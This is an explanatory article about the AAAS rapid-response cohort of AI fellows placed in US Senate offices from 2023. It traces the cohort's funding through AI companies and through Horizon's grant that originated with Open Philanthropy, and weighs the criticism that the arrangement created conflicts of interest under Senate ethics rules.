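# Open Philanthropy and the AAAS rapid-response cohort of AI policy fellows

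## What was the AAAS rapid-response cohort, and where did its fellows work?

The rapid-response cohort was a group of six AI specialists who began a year of work in the US Senate in autumn 2023. Five advised individual senators and the sixth worked for the Senate Banking Committee. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the scientific society that publishes the journal *Science*, recruited them in a hurry that summer, when Congress was taking up AI legislation and few of its staff understood the technology. AAAS recruited more such cohorts for 2024–25 and 2025–26.

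The cohort was part of the Science and Technology Policy Fellowships (STPF) programme. According to AAAS's *Who We Are*, STPF began in 1973 with seven fellows on Capitol Hill and grew to more than 250 a year across the federal government, with a staff of 20 and an annual budget of over $16 million. Its fellows in Congress are outside-funded, meaning they work full-time in a government office while an outside organisation pays their salary or stipend. The American Institute of Physics, for example, sends fellows to Congress through STPF and pays each $91,000 a year.

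Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It helped create the Horizon Institute for Public Service (Horizon), a nonprofit founded in 2022 that pays technology fellows in government and think tanks. Horizon chooses its own fellows separately from AAAS, but it also contributed $150,000 to the AAAS cohort, which is how Open Philanthropy's name became linked to the cohort.

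### Why Congress lacked technical staff

Congress used to employ its own technical experts in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. The office produced some 750 reports over the next 23 years, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. The heads of congressional committees requested the studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The office cost $22 million a year when Congress closed it in 1995, during Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government. Congress did not get a partial substitute until 2019, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, told Transformer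 that the team was "better than nothing" but not a one-for-one replacement.

Travis Moore ran into the gap when he was legislative director to Representative Henry Waxman. He had to work out a position on a cybersecurity bill and could find nobody in Congress to answer his technical questions, so he reluctantly took them to a large technology company. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon 2023), a Politico article and the main press account of the AAAS cohort, tells this story because Moore later founded TechCongress, a nonprofit that has paid for technologists in congressional offices since 2016.

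Congress is also short of money for permanent staff. Moore told Bordelon that two in three TechCongress fellows hope to keep working there after their fellowships, but slightly fewer than one in three manage it. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, whose office took one of the AAAS fellows, described congressional offices as "woefully underfunded and understaffed", especially in technology. The aide called outside fellowships an essential way to bring in mid-career staff and experts, but said Wyden would rather see Congress pay for such people itself. Kosar's further complaint, which would apply whoever paid the fellows, was that they typically leave within a year or two, so Congress accumulates hardly any expertise from them.

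### From a dinner to a cohort

The idea for an AI cohort came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive and longtime AAAS member. In 2023 Mundie still advised Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and he was also a strategic adviser to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. At a dinner that July, he asked the chief executive of AAAS, Sudip Parikh, whether the class of fellows about to start had any focus on AI legislation. AAAS assembles one class a year, and Mundie told Bordelon he had argued that if it waited for the next one, no specialists would reach Congress until September 2024. He thought the debate over AI law was already under way.

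AAAS does not often build a fellowship around a single issue, but Parikh agreed to do so. Mundie also wrote to friends, many of whom ran technology companies, about funding it, and five AI companies eventually supplied about a third of the money. People later objected to his role in founding the fellowship because they saw it as industry influence.

AAAS called for applicants on 21 July, so the dinner was at most three weeks earlier. Candidates had fifteen days, until 5 August, to apply for work starting on 1 September. The text of the call is public because a former fellow forwarded it that afternoon to a mailing list for linguistic anthropologists and encouraged members to apply (Ahearn, 2023, *Urgent*).

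AAAS sought expertise in machine learning, computer science, statistics and robotics, but also in psychology, economics and political science. STPF normally takes scientists with doctorates and experienced engineers with master's degrees, but the AI cohort was open to anyone with a bachelor's degree in science and five years' experience. Former STPF fellows could apply, as could current fellows who had not yet committed to a placement for the coming year.

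Oregon State University, which employed one of the fellows, reported 130 applicants, so AAAS accepted fewer than one in twenty. That fellow was Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Wagstaff (2026), in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, describes a panel interview over Zoom on 15 August, a job offer on 18 August and a flight to Washington on 30 August. The flight was forty days after the call went out.

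After a two-week orientation, AAAS congressional fellows find their own placements by interviewing with the offices of members and committees. Wagstaff counts about 90 openings for 36 fellows. The AI fellows were in their Senate offices by October, and Bordelon says the whole process took two months from conception to launch.

### The six fellows and what they did

| Fellow | Field | Earlier employers | Senate host |
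|---|---|---|---|
| Serena Booth | Computer science | University of Texas at Austin, Google | Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs (Democratic staff) |
| Soribel Feliz | Diplomacy and technology policy | Department of State, Meta, Microsoft | Bill Cassidy (Republican, Louisiana) |
| Cynthia Bailey Lee | Computer science | Stanford University | Martin Heinrich (Democrat, New Mexico) |
| Kiri Wagstaff | Computer science, machine learning | NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Oregon State University | Mark Kelly (Democrat, Arizona) |
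| Rebecca Voglewede | Neuroscience | National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders | Mike Rounds (Republican, South Dakota) |
| Eoghan Stafford | Political science | Centre for the Governance of AI | Ron Wyden (Democrat, Oregon) |

Five of the six fellows, all but Feliz, had doctorates. Booth and Feliz had worked for large technology companies. Some of the fellows were placed with Heinrich and Rounds, two of the three senators Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, relied on most for AI legislation.

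Wagstaff has said that she went to hearings and briefings on AI, assessed the technical side of bills that others had proposed, and met constituents, companies and federal agencies to learn what they wanted or feared from legislation. She also trained Kelly's staff to use AI. Because Kelly is a former astronaut and Wagstaff had worked on Mars rovers, she handled bills on NASA, aviation and commercial space too, though these had little to do with the cohort's purpose.

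Wagstaff also helped write legislation. She drew up a list of ideas for AI bills, Kelly told her which ones he wanted to pursue, and she developed those with colleagues. One became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to develop a national strategy for teaching consumers what AI can and cannot do, and to run a public campaign in several languages. The bill would also provide guidance on particular uses, such as personal finance and health care recommendations. Wagstaff's *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Literacy Work* describes the job as researching and drafting the bill, then building support for it in both chambers and outside Congress.

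Kelly and Rounds introduced the bill on 30 July 2024, about a month before Wagstaff's year ended. Voglewede, a fellow from the same cohort, worked in Rounds's office, but Wagstaff credits only "an excellent team" without naming its members. A companion bill followed in the House in September. Neither became law in that Congress, and in May 2025 four senators introduced a new bill that combined Kelly and Rounds's bill with another on AI education.

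This influence was real but modest. A fellow came up with the idea for a bill and did much of the work, a senator chose it from a list, and it dealt with consumer education rather than restrictions on AI companies. The fellows' arrival also did not lead quickly to regulation. Wagstaff's own tally of the 118th Congress, which sat until January 2025, includes AI provisions in laws on defence, aviation and fentanyl detection, but no regulation of AI.

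Booth's work for the Banking Committee was closer to regulation. *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, her talk for fellow computer scientists, starts with the difference between legislation, which Congress passes, and regulation, which agencies write under existing laws. The abstract of her *AI Governance and Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor* covers laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, especially consumer protection law in financial services, and the question of where gaps remain that only Congress can fill. These are lessons Booth drew afterwards rather than a record of her tasks, but they suggest what a technical adviser to a banking committee has to think about. Booth stayed beyond the first year; the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, dates her Senate fellowship from 2023 to 2025.

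### Senate offices, not federal agencies

All six fellows worked in the Senate, as AAAS had planned from the start. Its July 2023 call, titled "Rapid Response AI Fellows in Congress", offered places only in the personal and committee offices of members. Some descriptions of the cohort wrongly place it in federal agencies.

The error probably comes from confusion with the parent programme. STPF had 276 fellows in 2023–24, with 237 in the executive branch, 38 in Congress and presumably one in the judiciary, since the class covered all three branches. The six AI fellows were among the 38 in Congress. Anyone who knew STPF mainly for placing scientists in agencies could easily have assumed that the AI fellows worked there too.

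Some STPF fellows in the agencies dealt with AI. A few of them set up a discussion group in 2022, a year before the cohort existed. It grew into a network across federal agencies with workshops and speakers, according to the AI Policy Affinity Group's *Leadership Team* page. The group was for fellows already in post, and AAAS did not recruit its members as AI specialists for Congress.

Open Philanthropy's own Technology Policy Fellowship, which it ran before Horizon took over this kind of work, may have added to the confusion. Its first class had 15 people working on AI or biosecurity policy, and they did go to federal agencies, as well as to congressional offices and think tanks. Someone who mixed up the two programmes could conclude that Open Philanthropy funded a cohort of AI fellows whom AAAS placed in agencies, but no such cohort existed.

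### The later cohorts

AAAS had presented the 2023 cohort as a response to an emergency, but it assembled a second one in spring 2024, months before the fellowships began. One member was Dan Turner-Evans, a neuroscientist at UC Santa Cruz who had done his doctorate on solar energy. From 30 September 2024 he worked for the majority on the Senate Appropriations Subcommittee on Energy and Water Development, where he covered energy technologies and the use of AI in the subcommittee's field. Before he left, he listed the energy used to train and run AI models among his worries about the technology.

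For 2025–26, AAAS again chose six AI fellows, this time from more than 230 candidates. Guenevere Chen, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Texas at San Antonio, began a year in Senator Amy Klobuchar's office on 2 September 2025. Wood (2025), writing for Chen's university, reports that her interviews involved lawyers, former fellows, research scientists and chief technology officers.

By then the wider STPF programme had shrunk. AAAS counted 148 fellows in the 2025–26 class, with 102 in the executive branch, fewer than half as many as two years before. Another 38 worked in Congress, the same number as in 2023–24, and six of them were again AI fellows.

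AAAS also dropped the "rapid-response" name. For the class of 2026–27, it called the group the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI, after the branch of government the fellows serve, and let candidates apply for it directly through the ordinary STPF application, which opened in September 2025. Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) relayed AAAS's request for nominees, "including from industry".

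In the summer of 2026, Horizon advertised its own AI Rapid Response Fellowship. Its name resembles the AAAS cohort's old one, but the two programs are not otherwise connected. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes full-time work on AI security in executive branch offices for people with relevant experience, with salaries starting at $170,000, or $250,000 for senior fellows.

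## Who paid for the cohort, and did Open Philanthropy money reach it?

Five AI companies paid for about 35 percent of the 2023 cohort, and foundations, nonprofits and individual donors paid for the rest. No public source lists Open Philanthropy as a direct donor. Its money probably reached the cohort indirectly, because Horizon gave AAAS $150,000, and most of Horizon's funding up to then had come from Open Philanthropy's main backers.

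### What AAAS said about the donors

The five companies were Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. AAAS spokespeople gave Bordelon the 35 percent figure but no dollar amount. Neither the total budget nor each company's contribution is public.

Julia MacKenzie, AAAS's chief program officer, called the arrangement a "unique funding consortium". STPF as a whole gets the vast majority of its money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits. None of the five companies funded the wider programme that year, and spokespeople for Google and OpenAI said their companies had never made a grant to AAAS before. Google, IBM and OpenAI said they contributed to help Congress understand and regulate AI.

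Much less is known about the other 65 percent. Bordelon identifies only two of its donors, Horizon and Mundie, who put in a "small amount" of his own money. The remaining foundations, nonprofits and individuals are anonymous. If Open Philanthropy gave directly, its gift would be in this part of the budget.

### Horizon's $150,000

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, told Bordelon that the $150,000 came from "leftover general funds" and was meant to "help AAAS launch its AI program". A nonprofit may spend general funds as it chooses because no donor has tied them to a project.

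Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from US nonprofits' annual tax returns, confirms the amount, listing a $150,000 grant from Horizon to AAAS. Horizon made no grants in 2022, its first year, so this one dates from 2023. It was one of seven grants that year, totaling about $1.1 million. Horizon gave more to the Federation of American Scientists ($543,982) and TechCongress ($240,000).

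The filing labels those two larger grants as fellowship grants, but it labels the AAAS grant "General Support" and doesn't mention AI. Under that label, AAAS could have spent the money on anything, so the evidence linking it to the cohort is Zwetsloot's account. There is little reason to doubt him, since the amount and year both match.

### How Open Philanthropy's money got to Horizon

The connection began with Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship, which took applications until 15 September 2021. In its call for applicants, Open Philanthropy cited STPF as a successful similar programme. It planned to pay some fellows directly through scholarship grants and others through a think tank or partner organisation, depending mostly on the host's requirements.

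In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first class of fellows. The money covered grants to the fellows and to some of their hosts, along with other programme costs. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists the same amount. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, pays for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. AAAS did not host any of the fellows.

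Horizon grew out of that fellowship. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that Horizon "originally started the fellowship as consultants to Open Phil", until it could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows itself (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, October 2023). The Chronicle of Philanthropy described Open Philanthropy as Horizon's "initial funder" in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*.

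Horizon's first tax return supports that description. The public version, reproduced in Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, withholds donors' names, but readers can calculate the size of the largest gift from the return's public support test. To count as a publicly supported charity, a US nonprofit has to show that it does not depend too heavily on a few donors. A large private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of the nonprofit's total support, and the nonprofit reports the rest as excess.

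Horizon's total support in 2022 was $11,937,990, so the limit was $238,760. It reported an excess of $11,599,230. If a single donor was over the limit, that donor gave

$11,599,230 + $238,760 = $11,837,990.

Two donors over the limit would have had to give $12,076,750 between them, more than Horizon received in total. So exactly one donor was over the limit, and it gave $11,837,990.

Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a list drawn from grantmakers' tax filings, attributes exactly that amount to Good Ventures as general support. The list also shows a $100,000 grant in 2022 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, an affiliate of Open Philanthropy. The two gifts add up to exactly Horizon's income for that year.

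Grantable dates the Good Ventures grant to 2023, but Horizon already had $11.8 million in cash at the end of 2022, so the money must have arrived by then. The list also has $6,451,344 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022. That is hard to reconcile with Horizon's returns, because the two gifts above leave no room for it in 2022 and it is more than the total contributions Horizon received in 2023.

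### Why the $150,000 has no single donor

Horizon spent only $222,005 in 2022 and carried $11.7 million into the next year, all of it free of donor restrictions. During 2023 it took in another $4.35 million, including investment income, and spent $4.21 million. The gift to AAAS was part of that spending. Once unrestricted money is in one pool, a dollar from Good Ventures is no different from a dollar from anyone else, and the share of the gift that came from Good Ventures depends on the accounting rule one prefers:

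- If Horizon spent its oldest money first, the whole $150,000 came from Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, because the money carried over from 2022 was more than enough to cover everything Horizon spent in 2023.
- If every dollar spent was a proportional mix of the old money and the new, about 73 percent of the gift, or $109,000, came from those two donors' 2022 grants.
- If Horizon spent its newest money first, its income in 2023 covered all its spending for the year, and none of the gift came from the 2022 grants.

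Even under the last rule, some of the money could have come from Open Philanthropy, because most of Horizon's donors in 2023 are unknown. Apart from the misdated Good Ventures grant, Grantable lists only $140,000 in gifts for that year, while Horizon reported $3.93 million in contributions. When Politico asked Zwetsloot how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy, he did not answer.

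The word "leftover" fits the first rule best, since Horizon had so much unspent money from 2022, though Zwetsloot may only have meant that Horizon had not needed the $150,000 for its 2023 budget. Either way, Horizon could afford to give money away largely because Good Ventures had given it enough at the start to cover several years of spending. In that sense, Open Philanthropy's backers helped pay for the cohort. But Good Ventures gave the money before anyone had thought of the cohort, and there is no evidence that Open Philanthropy asked Horizon to pass any of it on to AAAS.

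### Did Open Philanthropy also give to AAAS directly?

No direct grant for the cohort appears in web searches or on a page of Open Philanthropy's grants database that lists 25 awards from around autumn 2023. That page includes $286,000 to the University of Maryland for a policy fellowship, so a grant to AAAS for its fellows would have fit among the awards listed.

This evidence is thin because it leaves out the rest of the database, Good Ventures' tax returns and AAAS's donor lists, where a direct gift would be most likely to appear. Even a complete search could miss a gift, since a grantmaker may publish a grant late or not at all, and Moskovitz and Tuna could have given as individuals.

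They could also have used a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants. Tax filings list such gifts under the name of the charity that holds the account. In 2024, for example, Horizon's two largest recorded gifts were $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, so the filings do not show whose money it was.

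Politico's reporting is some evidence against a direct grant. Politico had already investigated Open Philanthropy's funding of AI fellows when it published Bordelon's article on the AAAS cohort, which discussed both groups of fellows. Bordelon presented the AAAS cohort as an addition to Open Philanthropy's network and mentioned no connection between the two except Horizon. He would probably have reported a direct grant if he had known of one, but he may not have known, because AAAS did not name all of its donors.

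### How much of the cohort did Horizon pay for?

The cohort's budget is not public, so Horizon's share of it can only be estimated. The table uses an assumed cost per fellow of either $150,000 or $200,000, including salary, benefits, training and administration.

| Assumed cost per fellow | Cost of six fellows | Five companies (35%) | Horizon | All other donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $900,000 | $315,000 | $150,000 (17%) | $435,000 |
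| $200,000 | $1,200,000 | $420,000 | $150,000 (12.5%) | $630,000 |

Both assumptions are plausible given what similar fellowships cost. Horizon offers its own fellows $113,000 a year, according to Grantable, plus $15,000 for health care, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for relocation. That comes to as much as $134,000 before any spending on recruitment, training or staff. Open Philanthropy's first class of 15 cost about $191,000 per fellow including those expenses, although some of its think-tank placements may have lasted only six months. AAAS may have spent less because it already had STPF's staff and orientation programme. At $100,000 per fellow, Horizon's share would rise to 25 percent.

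Horizon gave more than the average company did under either assumption in the table. The five companies would have given an average of $63,000 if a fellow cost $150,000, or $84,000 at the higher cost. Their average would match Horizon's $150,000 only if the cohort cost over $2.1 million, or about $357,000 per fellow. Horizon may well have been one of the largest single donors, though Bordelon's headline was about Google and Microsoft.

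In the example, at most $150,000 of Open Philanthropy's money could have come through Horizon, even if it funded Horizon's entire gift. That is about a sixth of the cost of a $900,000 cohort. The example does not limit how much Open Philanthropy could have given directly. In the table, donors other than Horizon and the companies gave $435,000 or $630,000, and Mundie is the only one of them whose name is public.

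### Who paid for the later cohorts?

The names of the funders of the 2024–25 and 2025–26 cohorts are not public, so it is unclear whether the five companies gave again. UC Santa Cruz, for instance, announced Turner-Evans's place in the second cohort without naming a funder.

Horizon apparently did not give to AAAS again in 2024, the year the second cohort started work. It cut its grantmaking that year to two grants totaling $147,000. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which adds up Horizon's grants by recipient, puts AAAS's total at $150,000, or 12 percent of everything Horizon has given. That percentage is correct only if Horizon's total includes the 2024 grants, so neither seems to have gone to AAAS.

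AAAS may not have had donors committed to a third AI cohort by the end of 2024. STPF's director, Rashada Alexander, asked readers of AAAS's newsletter for former fellows, *Nov-Dec 2024* (2024), what the next rapid-response cohort should focus on. AAAS would have had little reason to ask if a funder had already paid for another group of AI specialists, though it did choose AI again.

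## How independent of its funders was the cohort?

AAAS said it kept the AI companies out of choosing the fellows and deciding which Senate office each one joined. That assurance is credible, but it did not cover individual donors or nonprofits such as Horizon. It also did not cover the choice of subject, which came from Craig Mundie, an adviser to two of the five companies.

### What AAAS promised

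Julia MacKenzie of AAAS told Bordelon that AAAS did not let the AI firms influence the selection of fellows or pick the fellows' offices. Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI also said they had no part in selecting, training or placing the fellows. Bordelon does not name Microsoft among the companies that said this.

The part about offices is easy to believe because fellows interviewed with offices that wanted a fellow, and there were more than twice as many openings as fellows. A company that wanted someone in a particular office would have needed both the fellow and the office to agree. Outsiders have no similar way to check how the fellows were selected, so they have to rely on what AAAS and the companies say.

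MacKenzie's statement was also limited to "the AI firms". It did not cover Horizon, which is not an AI firm, or Mundie, who put in some of his own money and, according to Bordelon, "substantially coordinated" the fellowship. There is no evidence that Horizon or Mundie chose any of the fellows, but AAAS did not publicly rule it out.

AAAS also pointed out that the companies did not fund the wider fellowship programme that year. But this meant that everything they gave went to the six fellows who were there to work on AI policy, and none of it to the 270 or so others.

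### Politico's critics and the replies

Bordelon's article of 3 December 2023 is the main public challenge to the cohort's independence. One critic, Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a nonpartisan watchdog, saw a conflict of interest in the companies' money and thought Mundie's extensive involvement made it worse. He said most people would be concerned if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee.

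Mundie told Bordelon that the fellowship was entirely his own initiative and that he had not discussed it beforehand with the companies he worked with. OpenAI confirmed that he had not acted on its behalf, and Microsoft declined to comment. Mundie's account may well be true, but it only addresses whether the companies planned the fellowship. Stretton's objection would apply even if they first heard of it when Mundie asked for money, because they still paid for staff who would work on laws affecting them.

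Mundie also defended the companies' role by arguing that good policy requires talking to the people who build the technology, rather than people who speculate about it. That is an odd defence of this cohort, which was tied to the industry more by its funding than by the fellows' backgrounds. Only two of the six had worked for large technology companies.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, worried more generally about the industry's power. She said technology firms had unprecedented amounts of money and a long record of using it to gain an unfair advantage. Other experts feared that Congress would be distracted from rules against biased, discriminatory or inaccurate AI.

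Two of the six host offices responded to Bordelon's questions. A spokesperson for Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Banking Committee, said Brown would always stand up to industry and special interests. An aide to Ron Wyden said the senator set the direction of his office's technology work.

Senators make the decisions, but advisers influence which options they see. Kiri Wagstaff, for example, drew up the list of ideas from which Mark Kelly chose the bill on AI education for consumers. Such a bill puts little burden on AI companies, which fits the critics' fear, but an adviser with no company money might just as easily have suggested a modest, bipartisan proposal like this. Nothing in Bordelon's article shows a funder steering a fellow's work.

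What offices would do without fellows also matters. Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, had once had to turn to a technology company for answers, and he argued that fellows who understand technology make Congress a firmer check on special interests. If an office would otherwise rely on a company lobbyist, a fellow partly funded by companies is probably the more independent source.

Zach Graves, who led the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center technology policy group, similarly considered the AAAS and TechCongress fellowships a valuable stopgap while Congress would not pay for its own experts. He disliked corporate funding for fellows who worked on matters in which the companies had a clear interest. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had two fellows whose positions were "presented by" Google and Facebook, an arrangement he thought was probably legal but almost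 certainly unethical. The AAAS fellows had no such corporate branding, and because AAAS combined money from many donors, no fellow had an obvious single patron.

Kevin Kosar's complaint that fellows leave too soon for Congress to build up expertise is partly right. About 24 percent of TechCongress's fellows (30 of 123) had become full-time congressional staff by 2025 (TechCongress, 2025). Congress gained a meaningful number of experts, but most fellows went elsewhere.

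### Which law allows outside-funded fellows?

Politico's earlier article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill and in the federal government. The Act allows certain outside organisations to assign their employees to a "Federal agency", usually for up to two years, but it does not appear to cover the offices where the AAAS fellows worked.

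The definition in the U.S. Code covers executive agencies, military departments and the courts. It also covers several bodies that serve Congress, including the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the long-closed Office of Technology Assessment. It does not cover the Senate, the House, their committees or the offices of their members.

The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but it would be a stretch to call a senator's personal office an agency similar to the Library of Congress. *Governing by Assignment*, a law review article, likewise describes the Act as a way to bring people temporarily into federal agencies. The relevant rules for the AAAS cohort were the Senate's own.

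### The Senate's ethics rules

Senate Rule 38 bans private donations, in cash or in kind, that support official Senate work. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics, in its 2003 ethics manual, allows outside-funded fellowships, even though a free full-time adviser might seem to be such a donation. The fellowship must be primarily for the fellow's educational benefit and not primarily a way of getting the office's work done. The supervising senator decides whether it meets that condition.

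The AI cohort did not fit this condition well. The fellows no doubt learned a great deal, but AAAS had recruited them because Congress needed their help, and Wagstaff's work on the consumer bill was ordinary staff work. A senator could reasonably approve such a fellowship, but few senators have much reason to refuse expert help that is free to their office.

Fellows must also follow most of the rules that apply to Senate staff. Rule 41, in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, requires anyone who works full-time for a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year to accept the Senate's code of conduct in writing. If a fellow's pay comes from outside the federal government, the fellow's supervisor must report who pays and how much when the fellow starts, at the end of each quarter and when the fellow leaves.

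Highly paid fellows must also disclose their personal finances. The salary threshold was $132,552 in 2021, according to the committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021). If AAAS paid its AI fellows close to the $91,000 that the American Institute of Physics pays, they were well below the threshold.

### Could the fellows work on AI at all?

Under the ethics manual's most important rule for this cohort, a fellow whose pay comes primarily from a single company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interests. The five AI companies' 35 percent share was too small to count as "primarily" in the ordinary sense, so the fellows were free to work on AI. Adding Horizon's gift, which did not come from an AI company, would raise the share to only about half under the cost assumptions used earlier.

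Other parts of the manual are stricter. When an umbrella organisation runs a fellowship, as AAAS did, the committee considers every source of the money. In the manual's example, a foundation, government agency or contractor pays for a professor's fellowship "in whole or in part". The sponsor's interests determine which issues the professor must avoid, and may rule out some committees altogether. On this approach, Horizon's interests count too. The manual leaves open whether the committee would also consider Horizon's own donors.

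The committee's current online guidance, *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, contains both versions. It repeats the "primarily funded" test, but an answer further down the page bars fellows from working on issues related to the interests of any outside entity that funds their programme. The page gives salary figures for 2025, so the wording may be newer than the first cohort. Read literally, the broader version would have stopped the AI fellows from doing the work AAAS recruited them to do, since all five companies had an interest in AI legislation.

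In practice the committee decides case by case and normally leaves the judgment to the supervising senator unless there is an actual conflict. It advises offices to consult it before a fellow starts, but Bordelon does not report whether any of the six did. The cohort probably passed the test about the main source of funding. But under the rules, fellows should also avoid the appearance of a conflict, and Stretton had a better case on that point.

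In one of the manual's examples, which resembles his comparison with banks, a defence contractor offers to lend an employee part-time to the Armed Services Committee while the employee keeps working for the contractor. The ethics committee recommends declining the offer. The AAAS fellows' situation was similar but less direct, because they did not work for the companies during the fellowship and their funding came through AAAS.

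### How well does the Senate enforce its rules?

Stretton's organisation, POGO, had examined outside-funded fellows years before the AI cohort existed. For *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, it reviewed all 2,014 forms on Senate fellows that were publicly available in April 2016. About 27 percent did not identify who paid the fellow, and about 24 percent left out the amount. Some offices had filed no forms for their fellows. At the time, anyone who wanted to read the forms had to visit a Senate office during business hours. The House required no such disclosure, so the AI fellows, who worked in the Senate, were at least in the more transparent chamber.

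A completed form can also be uninformative. POGO found one from the 1990s that named the governing board of the University of California as a fellow's employer, although the fellow came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory the university then managed. Similarly, an office could accurately have named AAAS as the source of an AI fellow's pay without mentioning Microsoft or Horizon.

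POGO also described fellows with much closer ties to a sponsor than the AI fellows had. UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, paid a fellow in Senator Lamar Alexander's office $168,000 a year. Alexander chaired the subcommittee that sets the laboratory's budget, and during the fellowship Alexander led a successful effort to exempt the Energy Department's laboratories from a law on oversight of their computer spending. POGO did not show that the fellow worked on the exemption, but it did show that a senator could host a fellow whose only sponsor had a direct stake in the senator's work. The Senate's rules therefore look like a weak safeguard for a cohort with many donors.

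In a later review, *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, POGO found at least two more apparent conflicts. It did not accuse the sponsors of deliberately using their fellows to manipulate legislation.

### How TechCongress limits its funders

TechCongress has stricter rules for its funders. Its first money came from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but Moore told Bordelon it had since cut its ties to the technology industry and turned to foundations such as Knight and Ford. In *About Us*, TechCongress says it takes no corporate money and no funder supplies more than a quarter of its budget. Funders also have no influence over the selection of fellows, their training or their offices.

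AAAS made nearly the same promise as TechCongress about people and offices, but only for the companies. The cohort may also have met TechCongress's limit on any one funder, since five companies shared 35 percent of the budget and Horizon's share was probably under a quarter. The clear difference is TechCongress's ban on corporate money, which would have cost AAAS about a third of the cohort's budget. TechCongress also places equal numbers of fellows with the two parties, while four of the six AI fellows worked for Democrats and two for Republicans.

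TechCongress was also wary of specialised fellowships. Moore said it was a "red flag" when applicants wanted to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. TechCongress looked for people with a general interest in technology policy, which gives a donor less control over what fellows work on. Some still ended up working on AI, including one who supported a bill by Senator John Thune that would have made companies assess the impact of their AI systems.

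In 2024 TechCongress made an exception and advertised a one-time AI Safety Fellowship, also called the AI Security Fellowship, with a stipend of $190,000 for a year in a federal agency. Like AAAS, it justified the programme by saying that the government's work on AI was urgent. Fellows had to sign a statement that they had no conflicts of interest, but it covered their own activities and finances, not those of the programme's donors.

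### Who chose the subject?

AAAS's safeguards do not address donors' influence over which subjects get fellows. A donor who wants Congress to pay more attention to AI need only fund AI specialists and let congressional offices compete for them, without choosing the fellows or their offices. In this case the request came from Mundie, who also helped find the money.

This kind of influence has limits. Funding AI fellows does not determine what they will recommend, and the same specialist could help a senator write a strict law or a lenient one. Congress was also already debating AI when Mundie made his proposal, so AAAS had a good reason to agree that was unrelated to donors. Still, Mundie's connections affected which need AAAS met that summer. Advocates for an equally urgent subject who did not know the heads of rich companies would have had a harder time getting six fellows into the Senate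 so quickly.

AAAS could reduce this influence by choosing the subject before it looks for donors and by consulting people with no money at stake. It began to do this in late 2024, when it asked former fellows to suggest topics.

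## What did Politico report about Open Philanthropy-backed staffers, and does it apply to the AAAS fellows?

Seven weeks before Politico reported on the AAAS cohort, it published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about a different group of fellows, whom Horizon chose and Open Philanthropy funded. None of the people in the article belonged to the AAAS cohort, although two Senate offices had fellows from both programmes. The criticism in the article about ties to AI companies applies more to the AAAS cohort than to Horizon, because OpenAI and four other companies gave money for the AAAS fellows, but the complaint that fellows steered Congress towards remote catastrophes hardly applies to the cohort.

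### Where the Horizon fellows worked

In the earlier of his two articles, published on 13 October 2023, Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Heinrich, Rounds and Todd Young of Indiana, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who had recently proposed licensing AI companies, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

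Other current and former Horizon fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Some were at think tanks, including the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Open Philanthropy's website listed 15 fellows in the first class, of whom ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. Five of the 15 worked on biosecurity rather than AI.

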